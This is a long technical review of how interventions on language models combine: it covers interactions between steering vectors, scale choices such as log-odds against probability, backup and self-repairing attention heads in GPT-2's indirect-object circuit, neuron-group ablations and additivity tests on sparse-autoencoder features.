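Suppose two interventions each add 2 to the log-odds, whether or not the other is on. They don't interact on the log-odds scale, but they may interact on the probability scale, depending on the model's starting probability.

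| Starting log-odds | Neither | Either one | Both | Interaction in probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.018 | 0.119 | 0.500 | +0.28 |
| −2 | 0.119 | 0.500 | 0.881 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.881 | 0.982 | −0.28 |

The curve that turns log-odds into probability is S-shaped. It gets steeper in its lower half, so the second intervention adds more than the first, and flattens in its upper half, so the second adds less. The same two features could therefore appear to reinforce each other on one set of prompts and appear partly redundant on another. Averaging the first and third rows of the table would give an interaction of zero.

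Other fields have the same problem. Rohrer and Arslan's *Precise Answers to Vague Questions* simulates a mentoring programme that reduces the share of employees who quit from 4.5% to 1.1% among remote workers and from 46.0% to 32.1% among on-site workers. These same four numbers show a larger effect for on-site workers in percentage points (13.9 against 3.4) but a larger effect for remote workers in log-odds (1.46 against 0.59).

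Effects also cannot be additive on every scale. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* points out that if two factors both affect an outcome, the size of one factor's effect must depend on the other factor when measured as a difference, as a ratio, or as both.

### Accuracy, floors and judge scores

Accuracy replaces the smooth curve with a step. If a model always picks the answer with the higher logit, it is right whenever its margin $m$, the right answer's logit minus the wrong one's, is above zero. Suppose again that each intervention adds 2 to the margin on every question. A question that starts at −3 needs both interventions, which gives an interaction of +1. A question that starts at −1 needs only one, so the second adds nothing and the interaction is −1. Over a whole test,

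$$I = \Pr(-4 < m \le -2) - \Pr(-2 < m \le 0).$$

Even when two interventions combine in the same way on two tests, they will show a positive interaction on a test where many wrong answers are far from right and a negative one on a test with many near misses. The 16-point interaction in the first example could have arisen this way if 20% of the questions had margins so low that A alone was not enough to correct the answer but A and B together were.

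Rates close to zero or 100% also force interactions. In Vetter and colleagues' Gemma 2 model, either of two steering interventions cut misalignment from 27.5% to about 1%, so the two reductions can't add up in percentage points. But they could still add up in log-odds. One intervention lowers the log-odds by about 3.6 and the other by about 3.4, so if these effects were additive, the two together would bring the rate to about 0.03%. We therefore can't tell from these figures whether the interventions act on the same mechanism. Even testing them together might not settle it, since distinguishing 0.03% from 0.5% would require thousands of graded answers.

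Sampling can hide changes in a model's word probabilities. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, note that steering may make words related to a concept more probable but still too rare to appear in sampled answers. Two interventions could each seem to do nothing alone and then have a visible effect together, just because only their combined effect is large enough to appear.

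Judge scores also lack a natural unit. In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) had GPT-4.1 score each answer from 0 to 100 for how strongly it showed a trait. A rise from 20 to 40 may not reflect as large a change in the model as a rise from 60 to 80. If it doesn't, an interaction of 10 points may only reflect how the judge spaces its scores. The psychologist Geoffrey Loftus raised the general problem in *On interpretation of interactions* (1978). Psychologists mostly measure the probability of a correct response in order to learn about something underlying it, such as memory. Loftus argued that they can't interpret the results without some account of how the two are related.

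### Which interactions survive a change of scale

An increasing scale can stretch or squeeze the differences between values, but it can't reverse the order of the values. Some interactions disappear on a suitable scale, while others remain on every such scale. *On the interpretation of removable interactions* (Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues, 2011) explains that an interaction between two factors is removable if neither factor's effect changes sign when the other is switched on.

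By this test, the interaction in the first example is removable. Accuracy was 40% with neither feature, 44% with B, 50% with A and 70% with both, so each feature helps with or without the other. A scale that assigns these results the values 0, 1, 2 and 3 makes the effects additive, since 1 + 2 = 3. But that scale treats the step from 50% to 70% as equal to the step from 40% to 44%, which is hard to justify. Berrington de González and Cox (2007), in *Interpretation of interaction*, argue that a scale should above all be interpretable, and that it would be a mistake to adopt an obscure one just to make effects additive. On the ordinary log-odds scale, the example still has a positive interaction of about 0.68.

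Suppose A raises accuracy by 20 points when B is off and lowers it by 20 points when B is on. The first effect stays positive and the second negative on any increasing scale, so no such scale can remove the interaction. Geneticists similarly distinguish interactions that change the size of a mutation's effect from those that reverse its direction. *Augmenting Biological Fitness Prediction Benchmarks with Landscapes Features from GraphFLA* (Huang, Zhou and Li, 2025) lists separate measures for the two, called magnitude epistasis and sign epistasis. In a medical example from Berrington de González and Cox, one type of hormone replacement therapy was associated with a 54% higher risk of endometrial cancer in women of normal weight and a 33% lower risk in obese women. They add that reversals are relatively rare, so a researcher who accepted only reversals as evidence of interaction would miss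 many important interactions.

A feature's effect in the two backgrounds is its main effect plus or minus half the interaction, which for A in the first example is 18 ± 8. Neither feature's effect reverses if half the interaction is smaller than both main effects, as it is here (8 is smaller than 18 and 12). *Buy three but get only two* states the general rule that in an experiment with two factors, the smallest of the three effects is always uninterpretable.

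Perfect redundancy is a borderline case. If accuracy is 40% with neither feature and 60% with A, B or both, no strictly increasing scale makes the effects additive, because adding the second feature has zero effect on every scale. If both features together gave 65%, rescaling could remove the interaction. A ceiling would also produce the perfectly redundant result. If the model can't answer more than 60% of the questions however hard it is steered, A and B could make separate contributions that are each enough to reach that limit. An experimenter who suspects a ceiling could use weaker steering, so that each feature alone raises accuracy only to 50%, and check whether adding the second raises it further.

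With only four runs, a scale that makes the effects additive always exists unless intervening on one feature reverses, removes or creates the other's effect. Finding such a scale is therefore not evidence that it is the right one. It becomes evidence if the same scale also makes the effects additive at other intervention strengths and for other pairs of features.

### Steering strength as a dose

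Increasing the steering strength doesn't always increase its effect. Taimeskhanov and colleagues analysed this mathematically in a simplified model and tested the predictions on eleven language models. As the strength increases, the probabilities of most words related to the target concept rise, peak and then fall, while a few words come to dominate. The total probability of the concept follows an S-shaped curve.

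Steering also makes the model worse at predicting ordinary text, and at low strengths this damage grows with the square of the steering strength. If two identical steering interventions each do one unit of damage, together they do four units, not two. At very high strengths, normalisation shrinks everything except the steering direction, and the output no longer depends on the prompt.

Bas and Novak steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours at strengths from 1 to 20. Trait scores peaked at low to moderate strengths and then declined, although some formatting traits kept benefiting from stronger steering. The answers became less coherent and relevant throughout the range. The theory predicts that a concept's total probability keeps rising, but the trait scores may have fallen because the judge scored whole answers, and an answer that repeats a few words about pirates doesn't read like a pirate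 talking.

With an inverted U, two doses that are helpful separately can overshoot together. Suppose features A and B push in the same direction, and a trait score depends on their total dose $x$:

$$T(x) = 20 + 40x - 10x^2.$$

The score peaks at 60 when $x = 2$.

| Dose of each feature | Neither | Either one | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20 | 37.5 | 50 | −5 |
| 1.5 | 20 | 57.5 | 50 | −45 |

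At the higher dose, B adds 37.5 points on its own but subtracts 7.5 when A is on. Lowering the dose removes this reversal, but changing the outcome's scale would not. Tripling both doses makes the interaction nine times as large, as the curvature formula predicts when the second derivative is constant.

So a reversal in a steering experiment is weak evidence that two features have conflicting roles, because the joint push may have been too strong. A better experiment would repeat the four runs at several strengths and compare the joint push with a single push of the same total length. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen made this comparison by steering three features at 500 each and one feature at 1,000.

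They also found that a feature's effect can change in kind as it is turned up. One Qwen feature appeared to represent statements in which the model says it is only an AI. Without steering, the model made such statements in 87.5% of its answers to questions about its identity. With the feature turned up by 500, it began to write like a contemplative philosopher instead, though only a minority of these answers were fully coherent. With the feature turned up by 1,000, the statements disappeared. If a second feature pushed partly in the same direction, it could move the model from one kind of answer to another, and someone who measured only the rate of AI statements would record a large interaction.

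For another Qwen feature, an apparent inverted U was only the text breaking down. Joint experiments need careful checks for this. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found that the usual tests for repetitive loops and abnormal length detected no breakdown in some settings where the variety of words had fallen to a third of its normal level.

### Whether to prefer the logit scale

Measuring interactions in log-odds removes the curvature of the final conversion to probabilities, so any interaction that remains comes from the model's own layers. Log-odds also have no floor or ceiling. Researchers who test drug combinations face the same choice of scale when they measure the proportion of cells that survive, and *A shape-constrained regression and wild bootstrap framework for reproducible drug synergy testing* recommends log-odds as the default for such data.

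There is also some direct evidence from language models. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) asked Llama 3.1 8B whether it would say various statements typical of, for example, a psychopath or a narcissist. They steered the model towards each persona with strength $m$ and also put up to 128 example answers in the prompt. Their formula for the log-odds of an answer that fits the persona is

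$$\ell = am + b + \gamma N^k,$$

where $N$ is the number of examples, and $a$, $b$, $\gamma$ and $k$ are constants fitted to the data. The formula has no interaction term, yet its predictions for steering strengths left out of the fitting had a correlation of 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities. On the probability scale the two interventions interact strongly, since a little steering can tip the model into the persona when the prompt already contains enough examples.

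This supports log-odds as a sensible first choice for questions with two answers. It's weaker evidence about pairs of features, because the second intervention was a change to the prompt. Even with a high correlation, an interaction term might improve the predictions. Steering also stopped having a regular effect when it was too strong, so log-odds don't solve the problem of dose.

The case for comparing effects as probabilities is that probabilities measure what happens to users. Suppose two interventions each raise the rate of harmful answers from 2% to 12% alone, but to 50% together. Adding the separate effects would give only 22%, so users receive 28 more harmful answers per hundred than if the probabilities added, even if the effects do add in log-odds. Berrington de González and Cox make a similar point about public health, where differences in probability correspond directly to numbers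 of people. Rohrer and Arslan argue that the right scale depends on the decision. A company that wants to prevent as many resignations as possible should look at probabilities, whereas one that expects conditions to change might care more about the underlying tendency to quit.

Log-odds can also mislead when rates are close to 0% or 100%. A drop from 1% to 0.1% counts for as much as a drop from 50% to about 9%, although in an experiment with 1,000 answers it means going from ten bad answers to one. If the experimenter sees no bad answers, the log-odds are minus infinity and the interaction can't be calculated. This often matters in safety research, where rates of zero are common.

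Averaging over prompts can also create an apparent interaction that is absent from every individual prompt. Suppose half the questions on a test start at log-odds of −4 and half at +4, and two interventions each add 2 to the log-odds on every question, whether applied alone or together. The average probability of a right answer goes from 50% to 56% with one intervention and 75% with both. Converting these averages back into log-odds gives an interaction of 0.63, although no individual question has one. To study how a model combines two features, researchers should therefore calculate the interaction from the logits on each prompt and then average. This is straightforward when the outcome is a choice between two tokens, as in most experiments on attention heads. It is much harder for long answers graded by a judge, so in those cases it is more practical to report the interaction on both scales,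 as Rohrer and Arslan recommend, and check whether the conclusion changes.

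## What happens when attention heads and neurons are ablated together

Researchers have studied the effects of ablating attention heads together most thoroughly on a task where a model chooses between two names. A typical prompt is "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct continuation is "Mary", the indirect object, and the most likely mistake is "John". *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports that GPT-2 small gets about 80% of these prompts right. Researchers usually measure the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John".

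### The indirect-object circuit and its backups

GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) traced the task to a circuit (a group of components that together produce a behaviour) containing 26 of these heads.

| Heads | Number | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token, induction and previous-token | 9 | Detect that "John" occurs twice, and where |
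| S-inhibition | 4 | Reduce the name movers' attention to "John" |
| Name mover | 3 | Copy the remaining name, "Mary", to the output |
| Negative name mover | 2 | Push the output away from the name that the name movers favour |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Contribute more when the name movers are missing |

Ablating heads one at a time doesn't reveal the backups, because most of them contribute little while the name movers are working. The 2022 study found them by ablating all three name movers at once and then measuring the other heads again. It kept eight whose direct effect on the outcome was now above 2%, a choice described in the paper as arbitrary. Only four of the eight behave much like name movers.

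Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measured how much the backups hide. In the intact model the logit difference was 2.57, and the three name movers' direct contribution to it was 2.52. Setting their outputs to zero should have been disastrous, but the logit difference fell only to 2.29. Researchers call this self-repair: other components change in a way that makes up for the loss. The same experiment on larger groups of heads gave these drops in the logit difference:

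| Heads ablated | Sum of single effects | Joint effect |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 8 backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Ablating all 11 heads does almost twice as much damage as the single effects predict. The interaction between the name movers and the backups is 1.30 − 0.28 − 0.30 = 0.72, which is more than half of the joint effect. The effects were roughly additive for a random set of 11 heads and nearly additive within each group, so a researcher who tested for interactions only within the groups would have found almost none.

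### Two ways to measure one head

Vaidyanathan and colleagues show that interactions also affect the measurement of a single head. They paired each of 1,000 prompts with a corrupted version, the same sentence with every name replaced and no name repeated. A head can then be tested by noising or denoising. Noising runs the model on the original prompt but gives the head its output from the corrupted one. Denoising runs the model on the corrupted prompt but gives the head its output from the original.

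These correspond to the two columns of the 40/50/44/70 example, with the head as feature A and everything that bypasses the head as feature B. Denoising switches A on alone, and noising removes A from the pair. The results therefore differ by exactly the interaction:

$$\text{noising effect} = \text{denoising effect} + \text{interaction}.$$

Vaidyanathan and colleagues call the denoising effect "pure" because nothing else in the model carries information from the original prompt. Noising is the more common test, so most studies report its result as the head's measured effect, though it can differ greatly from the denoising effect.

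| Head | Role | Pure effect | Interaction | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | Name mover | 2.575 | −2.281 | 0.294 |
| L9H6 | Name mover | 1.085 | −1.558 | −0.473 |
| L8H6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 | 1.236 | 1.214 |
| L5H5 | Induction | 0.020 | 1.062 | 1.082 |
| L10H7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 | 0.365 | −1.249 |

L9H9 (head 9 in layer 9, both counted from zero) ranks first among the model's heads by pure effect but twelfth by measured effect, because the rest of the model already favours "Mary" on the original prompt and removing the head changes little. L9H6 falls from second to 142nd, and its effect changes sign. Restoring its original output on the corrupted prompt raises the logit difference by 1.09, but removing that output on the original prompt also raises it, by 0.47, so no change of scale could make the head's effect additive.

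The opposite happens to the heads near the start of the circuit. L8H6 ranks 133rd by pure effect and first by measured effect. This is probably because these heads only redirect attention between names in the prompt. The corrupted prompt contains neither "John" nor "Mary", so redirecting attention there can't make "Mary" more likely. A name mover still can, because its output already carries the name.

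Ranking heads by pure effect and ranking them by measured effect each leave out a different part of the circuit, so Vaidyanathan and colleagues argue against treating the pure effect as correct and the interaction as an error to subtract. The 26 heads with the largest pure effects include only one of the nine duplicate-token, induction and previous-token heads, which the name movers depend on. Ranking by measured effect puts all nine in the top 26 but moves the four backups that behave like name movers from places 4–12 down to places 15–128.

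The rank correlation between the two measures was 0.51 across all 144 heads in GPT-2 small, and only 0.15 in GPT-2 medium. Two researchers could therefore correctly patch one head at a time in the same model, on the same task, and publish lists of important heads that barely agree. All these figures are averages, and the effects vary a lot between prompts. For 22 of the 26 circuit heads, the standard deviation of the pure effect was larger than its average.

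### Ablating the circuit and ablating everything

Ablating more heads together can also do less damage than ablating fewer. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues replaced the outputs of the circuit's 26 heads with those from the corrupted prompt, the logit difference fell by an average of 4.75. When they did the same to all 144 heads, it fell by only 3.68. The drop was smaller with all 144 heads on 860 of the 1,000 prompt pairs.

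The discrepancy comes from the other 118 heads. Ablating them while the circuit is intact lowers the logit difference by 1.44, so they seem to help. Ablating them after the circuit has been ablated raises it by 1.08, so without the circuit they push the model towards the wrong name. Neither number measures their contribution in general. Researchers often evaluate a circuit by ablating everything outside it, which reveals only the 1.44 drop.

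Individual heads interact in two ways. Some work in series, where one head uses information that another supplies. Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested all 36 pairs of an S-inhibition head with one of the nine heads that feed it, and in every pair the joint damage was less than the sum of the separate damages. Ablating L8H6 and L5H5 separately caused damage of 1.21 and 1.08, but ablating both caused about 1.79, because ablating one head in a series leaves less for the second ablation to disrupt. Other heads work in parallel, and their joint damage exceeds the sum. Ablating the backup head L10H2 causes damage of 0.05 in the intact model and 0.31 once the name movers are ablated.

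It's hard to predict which heads will behave as backups. Three of the four that most resemble name movers (L10H10, L10H1 and L9H0) had about the same effect whether or not the name movers were ablated. The effect of L11H2, which resembles name movers less, changed more than that of any other backup. It lowered the logit difference by 0.36 in the intact model and raised it by 0.24 when the name movers were ablated. An interaction between one head and the rest of the model, such as the −2.281 for L9H9, doesn't show which other heads are responsible. Researchers have to ablate particular heads together to find out.

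### Finding backups without testing every combination

The circuit's 26 heads have more than 67 million subsets, too many to ablate one by one. Gong and colleagues' method, conditional co-ablation, instead tests each head against a single chosen set. The researcher first chooses a set of primary components, here the three name movers. They then ablate each remaining head twice, once in the intact model and once with the primary set already ablated, and rank the heads by how much the size of their effect grows. For GPT-2 small, this takes two runs for each of the 141 remaining heads plus two shared runs, or 284 passes over the prompts.

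The change in a head's effect is exactly the sum of all the interactions that link the head to the primary set. With three name movers there are seven of these: three with one name mover, three with two, and one with all three. The method measures only their total, so a positive interaction could cancel a negative one.

Gong and colleagues also prove that the second background is necessary. If a backup does nothing until the primary set fails, its single effect and gradient in the intact model are both zero, as they are for a head unrelated to the task. No score based on testing heads separately in the intact model can distinguish the two. Real backups are somewhat easier to detect, but the practical gap between the methods is still large. Given one of the eight documented backups and one other head, both chosen at random, conditional co-ablation ranks the backup higher 94% of the time, compared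 with 60% for ordinary single ablation and 50% for guessing.

Ablating other heads that did similar damage to the model did not produce the same response in the backups. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, damage to the task and disturbance to the output. With these as the primary set, the backups ranked slightly lower than other heads. The response was also not a side effect of normalisation, since holding the normalisation constants at their original values left the backups with about 80% of their growth and made them easier to distinguish from other heads.

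The evidence from outside this circuit is weaker. Gong and colleagues compared their scores with a separate measure of self-repair in 12 cases (four groups of GPT-2 heads, each with three prompt forms). The rank correlation was positive in 11 of them but averaged only 0.12. Even in the original circuit, just four of the eight highest-ranked heads were documented backups, though that may be due as much to the list of backups as to the method. With the name movers ablated, preventing the eight highest-ranked heads from changing their outputs caused a further drop of 0.90, compared with 0.57 for the eight documented backups.

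### Self-repair or standing opposition

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that compensating components already oppose the main signal in the intact model, in proportion to its strength. On their account, ablating the signal also removes this opposition. The result looks like a backup component switching on to repair the damage, although nothing has switched on.

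An ordinary ablation can't distinguish the two accounts because it tests only one strength. Ahmad and colleagues therefore varied the strength. They gave four instruction-tuned models statements to judge as true or false, and paired each statement with one that differed only in the fact asserted. In each model they found one or two neurons, which they call the core, that carried more than half of the effect on the answer. They then moved the core in steps from its normal value ($\lambda = 1$) through the midpoint of the pair ($\lambda = 0$) to its value on the opposite statement ($\lambda = -1$). At each step they measured the contribution $E$ of components in later layers, and fitted a straight line:

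$$E(\lambda) = c + \gamma\lambda.$$

For one neuron in Gemma 2 9B, on true statements, the fitted values are $c = -0.33$ and $\gamma = -0.73$. The neuron lowers the margin of the right answer by 1.06 in the intact model and by 0.33 with the core at the midpoint, but raises it by 0.40 with the core reversed. Someone who tested it only with the core reversed would think the neuron was a backup. Of the 81 components that the core could affect, 68 had a slope $\gamma$ reliably different from zero, and in 52 of those the slope was negative, as it is for this neuron.

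Ahmad and colleagues repeated the test on the indirect-object circuit, with the name movers L9H6 and L9H9 as the core. Ten heads from the published circuit lie in later layers. The responses of seven fitted a line with a negative slope. L10H7, a negative name mover, had the steepest slope at −0.89, and the next steepest was −0.13. Two backups, L10H6 and L10H1, had slopes too close to zero to distinguish from no response. The tenth head, L11H10, had a curved response that became straight when they also held L10H7 fixed, so its interaction with the name movers depended on L10H7.

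Other results fit this account well for L10H7. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that L10H7 lowers the logit difference by 1.25 in the intact model but raises it by 0.27 once the name movers are ablated. Gong and colleagues' figures also suggest that much of the apparent repair comes from reduced opposition. When they ablated the name movers, the eight backups' direct contribution rose by 1.11, from 0.57 to 1.68. The direct contribution of the other 133 heads, which include both negative name movers, rose by slightly more, from −0.77 to 0.39.

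The account fits the backups less well in one respect, because as a group they contribute 0.57 towards the right answer in the intact model, so they aren't opposing it overall. But there is good evidence that they respond gradually. Gong and colleagues weakened the name movers in steps of 25% and measured the extra damage from ablating a backup at each step. The damage rose almost linearly, from 0.047 to 0.062, 0.076, 0.090 and 0.104, with no sign of a threshold. However, these are averages over heads and prompts, and a mixture of abrupt switches at different levels of weakening could produce the same line.

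The evidence also supports a smooth response more strongly than a linear one. On the true-or-false task, interpolating between the measured points on either side of a withheld point predicted it better than the fitted line did. Beyond $\lambda = -1$, the responses level off.

The dispute matters less for assigning credit than for finding interactions. A nonzero slope is itself an interaction between the component and the core, and ablating the name movers alone gives 0.28 while ablating them with their backups gives 1.30, whether the later heads step in or merely stop resisting. But if the response is smooth, as the gradual account holds, weakening a component slightly should be enough to reveal which others depend on it, without pushing the model into states that never occur in normal use.

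### Every subset of twelve neurons

The evidence for single effects is stronger for neurons. In 2026 the interpretability company Goodfire published an experiment on Qwen3-32B, which had correctly answered "Scar" to a riddle about *The Lion King*. Removing a group of 18 neurons made the model answer "Simba" and lowered the probability of "Scar" to 0.24. Removing 18 random neurons from the same layers left it at 0.91. The experiment shows that the group matters, but not whether all 18 neurons do or whether they act separately.

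In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) examined the same kind of effect in groups of 12 neurons in three smaller models. A group that size has 4,096 subsets, few enough to test them all. Questions such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" required two steps. The model has to work out that the main character is Simba and then that Scar killed Simba's father. Yavuz set the 12 neurons to the activations they have on a question that asks only for the first step, whose answer is "Simba", and measured how far the logit of "Scar" fell relative to that of "Simba".

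Changing all 12 neurons made the model prefer the intermediate answer in 28 of 32 cases, whereas changing 12 random neurons never did. The sum of the single-neuron effects, multiplied by one constant for each group, predicted the effects of the subsets well. The median $R^2$ (the share of variation the prediction explains) was 0.90 in Qwen3-1.7B, 0.89 in Llama-3.2-1B and 0.84 in Gemma-3-1B. Only 22 of 2,112 neuron pairs had an interaction above the counting threshold.

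This is the best evidence so far that single effects can predict joint ones, but it has limits. The constants were about 0.8, so the joint effect of a subset was typically about a fifth smaller than the sum of its single effects. A shortfall of that size can occur without any strong pairwise interactions. A group of 12 neurons has 66 pairs, and if each pair's interaction reduced the summed effect by only 0.3%, the whole group would fall short by about 20%. The threshold for counting an interaction was at least three times the numerical noise, which reached 0.5 logits in some cases, so interactions of more than a logit could go uncounted. Yavuz also chose neurons that each had a large measured or estimated effect alone, so a neuron that matters only in combination would probably have been left out.

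Near-additive effects didn't mean that the whole group was needed to change the answer, or that only one set of neurons could change it. On the *Lion King* question, ablating four neurons was enough in Qwen, seven in Gemma and eight in Llama. In 17 of the 28 cases where ablating the whole group changed the answer, two subsets with no neuron in common could each do it. This can happen without redundancy between neurons. Suppose the right answer leads by 3 logits, and ablating each of 12 neurons reduces the lead by 1, with perfectly additive effects. Ablating any four reverses the answer, so there are three separate sets of four and no single neuron is necessary. Yavuz found separate subsets more often when the lead was small, in 13 of 15 cases with a lead below 4 logits and 4 of 13 with a larger one. That cut-off was chosen after looking at some of the data.

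In an earlier experiment, Yavuz tested whether an additive effect shows what a group of neurons represents. Qwen3-0.6B answered questions about capital cities by choosing between two options. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the right answer's lead by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had no effect. The effects were almost perfectly additive ($R^2$ = 0.99, with no interacting pairs), and zeroing the same 12 neurons reduced the lead by 24% on ten new questions. By the usual standards, this set of neurons seems to represent knowledge about capitals.

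But replacing the neurons' activations with those from other capital questions changed almost nothing. The activations were nearly the same on every question, so they couldn't have carried information about Paris in particular. Zero ablation had removed a constant that the model relies on, so the resulting damage didn't show where the model stores that information. Because the neurons' effects are additive, we can divide credit cleanly among them, but additivity doesn't tell us what the neurons do.

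The two-step questions passed this test only partly. The 12 neurons had much less effect on other questions than on their own, so they carried specific information. However, giving them activations from an unrelated two-step question still removed most of the right answer's lead, so some of the shift towards "Simba" came from general disruption.

### Weak alone and strong together

Tzanakakis, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Structure is not mechanism*, found a much larger gap between separate and joint effects in DNABERT-2, a transformer trained on DNA sequences. They ablated rows of weights in its feed-forward layers, where each row produces one entry of a layer's output. Ablating one row raised the model's loss by 0.0218 and ablating another raised it by 0.0064, increases so small that anyone who screened the rows separately would have discarded both. Ablating the two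 together raised the loss by 2.0400, about 72 times the sum of the separate increases.

The size of the interaction depended strongly on the strength of the ablation. With both rows at half strength, the interaction was 0.0528, 38 times smaller than with both at zero. The curvature formula for small changes predicts a factor of only four, so full ablation was well outside the range where that approximation works. A weak ablation alone would have revealed the interaction, but not how large it could become.

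Tzanakakis and colleagues found that in the language model SmolLM2-1.7B, ablating an apparently unimportant row prevented nearly all the damage from ablating an important one. Ablating the important row alone raised the loss by 287%, ablating the other alone raised it by 2.2%, and ablating both raised it by only 2.1%. Because a programming error could easily produce this pattern, they wrote a second, independent version of the experiment and got the same numbers. They offer no mechanism for the effect.

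Each of these cases comes from a single model, and the researchers chose the rows because their activations were unusually large. The cases therefore provide little evidence of how often such pairs occur.

### When single effects predict joint ones

Single effects are most reliable when the intervention is small. On a task where the corrupted prompt only changes one word between singular and plural, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.996 between noising and denoising. On the indirect-object task, swapping the two names instead of replacing them all raised the correlation in GPT-2 small from 0.51 to 0.92. But with the swapped names, none of the four induction heads ranked in the top 26 by measured effect, not even L5H5, which had ranked second when all the names were replaced. A smaller change to the prompt can make effects look additive by leaving part of the mechanism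 untouched.

Additivity among random components is weak evidence for the same reason. Most heads do very little on a given task, and effects near zero usually add up to something near zero. Yavuz's neurons are stronger evidence because their effects were large. They may have been close to additive because each supplied a small part of the same signal at one token, whereas the heads of the indirect-object circuit perform different functions and depend on each other's outputs.

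Knowing how components are connected helps predict whether the sum of their single effects will overestimate or underestimate their joint effect. The sum tends to be too high for components in series and too low for components that can replace each other. Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested this on the first four MLPs of GPT-2 small, in a task where the model completes a sentence with a year later than the one given. MLP 0 feeds into the other three, and ablating it with any of them did less damage than the sum. Ablating MLPs 1 and 2 separately did damage of 0.37 and 0.52, a sum of 0.89, but ablating them together did 1.11, which suggests that their functions overlap. Earlier work had described these MLPs mainly as a chain and had not ablated them in combination.

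Even when single effects don't predict the size of a joint effect, they may be good enough for choosing what to ablate. Gong and colleagues ablated four important heads in each of eight other language models, then ablated ten more, chosen by various methods. Ten heads chosen by conditional co-ablation did more damage than ten chosen by single ablation in five of the models, and less in the other three, including Llama 3.1 8B. In one of the five, Qwen2.5-7B, the difference was about sevenfold. A researcher couldn't have told from the single effects which method would do more damage in a given model.

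## What happens when sparse-autoencoder features are removed or steered together

Attention heads and neurons are parts of the model itself, whereas SAE features are directions that researchers find afterwards. Researchers hope that each feature stands for one idea, which might make the effects of features easier to add up. In October 2026, Ma and colleagues tested this in two ways, by removing features that were already active on a prompt and by steering features that another team had published.

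### Keeping and removing random subsets

For each prompt, Ma and colleagues take the activation at one layer and one token and find its 16 strongest SAE features. They keep a random subset $S$ of these, subtract the contributions of the others, and record the outcome $Y(S)$, usually a difference between two logits. Sixteen features have 65,536 subsets, so they sample 384, with each feature equally likely to be kept or removed.

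They use 256 of these subsets to fit an additive model, which has a constant and one number per feature:

$$\hat{Y}_1(S) = c + \sum_{i \in S} a_i.$$

A second model, the pairwise one, also has a number $b_{ij}$ for each of the 120 pairs, which counts only when both features are kept. Both models then predict the outcomes of the remaining 128 subsets. The additivity residual is the share of the variation between subsets that a model fails to predict:

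$$R = \frac{\text{mean of } \big(Y(S) - \hat{Y}(S)\big)^2}{\text{variance of } Y(S)}.$$

A residual of 0 means perfect prediction, and 1 means the model does no better than always guessing the average. Ma and colleagues also report the rank correlation between predicted and actual outcomes, which is 1 if the model puts all the subsets in the right order.

Both measures are more forgiving than they look. Here is the best additive model for the example in which accuracy is 40 with neither feature, 50 with A, 44 with B and 70 with both:

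| | Neither | B only | A only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual accuracy | 40 | 44 | 50 | 70 |
| Best additive model | 36 | 48 | 54 | 66 |

The fit spreads the 16-point interaction evenly over the four runs, so every prediction is off by 4 points and the mean squared error is 16. The variance of the four accuracies is 133, which gives a residual of 16/133, or 0.12. The model explains 88% of the variation and ranks all four runs correctly, even though the interaction is more than half of the joint gain. This is because squaring shrinks the 4-point errors relative to the larger differences in accuracy between runs.

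The numbers $a_i$ also differ from the results of one-at-a-time tests because they are main effects, measured with about half of the other 15 features missing. In the example they are 18 and 12, while the effects of switching each feature on alone are 10 and 4. An additive model can therefore fit well even when the sum of the individual effects measured in the intact model poorly predicts their combined effect.

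### How well single effects predict removals

Ma and colleagues ran this test in 18 settings, using six tasks on each of Gemma-3 4B, Mistral-7B and Llama 3.1 8B. The tasks included copying a name, making a verb agree with its subject, recalling a fact and the indirect-object task. The median residual of the additive model ranged from 0.015 to 0.082. Its rank correlation averaged 0.978 and was never below 0.960. Main effects are almost enough if the goal is only to find which combinations of features matter most.

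The pairwise model raised the average rank correlation to 0.996 and did better in all 18 settings. Having more coefficients would not alone explain this improvement, because when Ma and colleagues replaced the 120 pairs with 120 randomly chosen groups of three, predictions were worse than with pairs in every setting.

Predicting whether removing a given group raises or lowers the outcome compared with the intact model is a stricter test, and main effects do less well on it. Averaged over the 18 settings, the additive model gets the direction wrong for about 9% of subsets and the pairwise model for about 5%. Even a residual of 0.04 means the typical error is a fifth of the typical spread between subsets, because the square root of 0.04 is 0.2.

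These results come from layers about two thirds to three quarters of the way through each model, and interactions were usually larger at earlier layers. For factual recall in Mistral-7B, the residual was 0.27 at layer 8 and 0.055 at layer 24, probably in part because less computation follows a late layer. Subtracting only half of each contribution also lowered the residual in eight of the nine settings where Ma and colleagues tried it, as expected if curvature produces the interactions.

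More accurate reconstruction by an SAE doesn't guarantee that its features have more additive effects. Ma and colleagues compared six SAEs for the same layer of Gemma-3 1B and found almost no relationship between how accurately an SAE reconstructed a prompt's activation and how often the additive model got the direction of an effect wrong.

### Whether SAE features are better units than other directions

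Many other sets of 16 vectors span the same part of the activation space as the 16 contributions on a prompt and have the same sum. Ma and colleagues generated such sets by random rotation and repeated the experiment with them in place of the SAE features. The SAE features had the lower median residual in all 18 settings. The gap was widest on Mistral-7B's task of choosing between gendered pronouns (0.024 against 0.141), and there was almost no gap on its number-comparison task (0.065 against 0.066).

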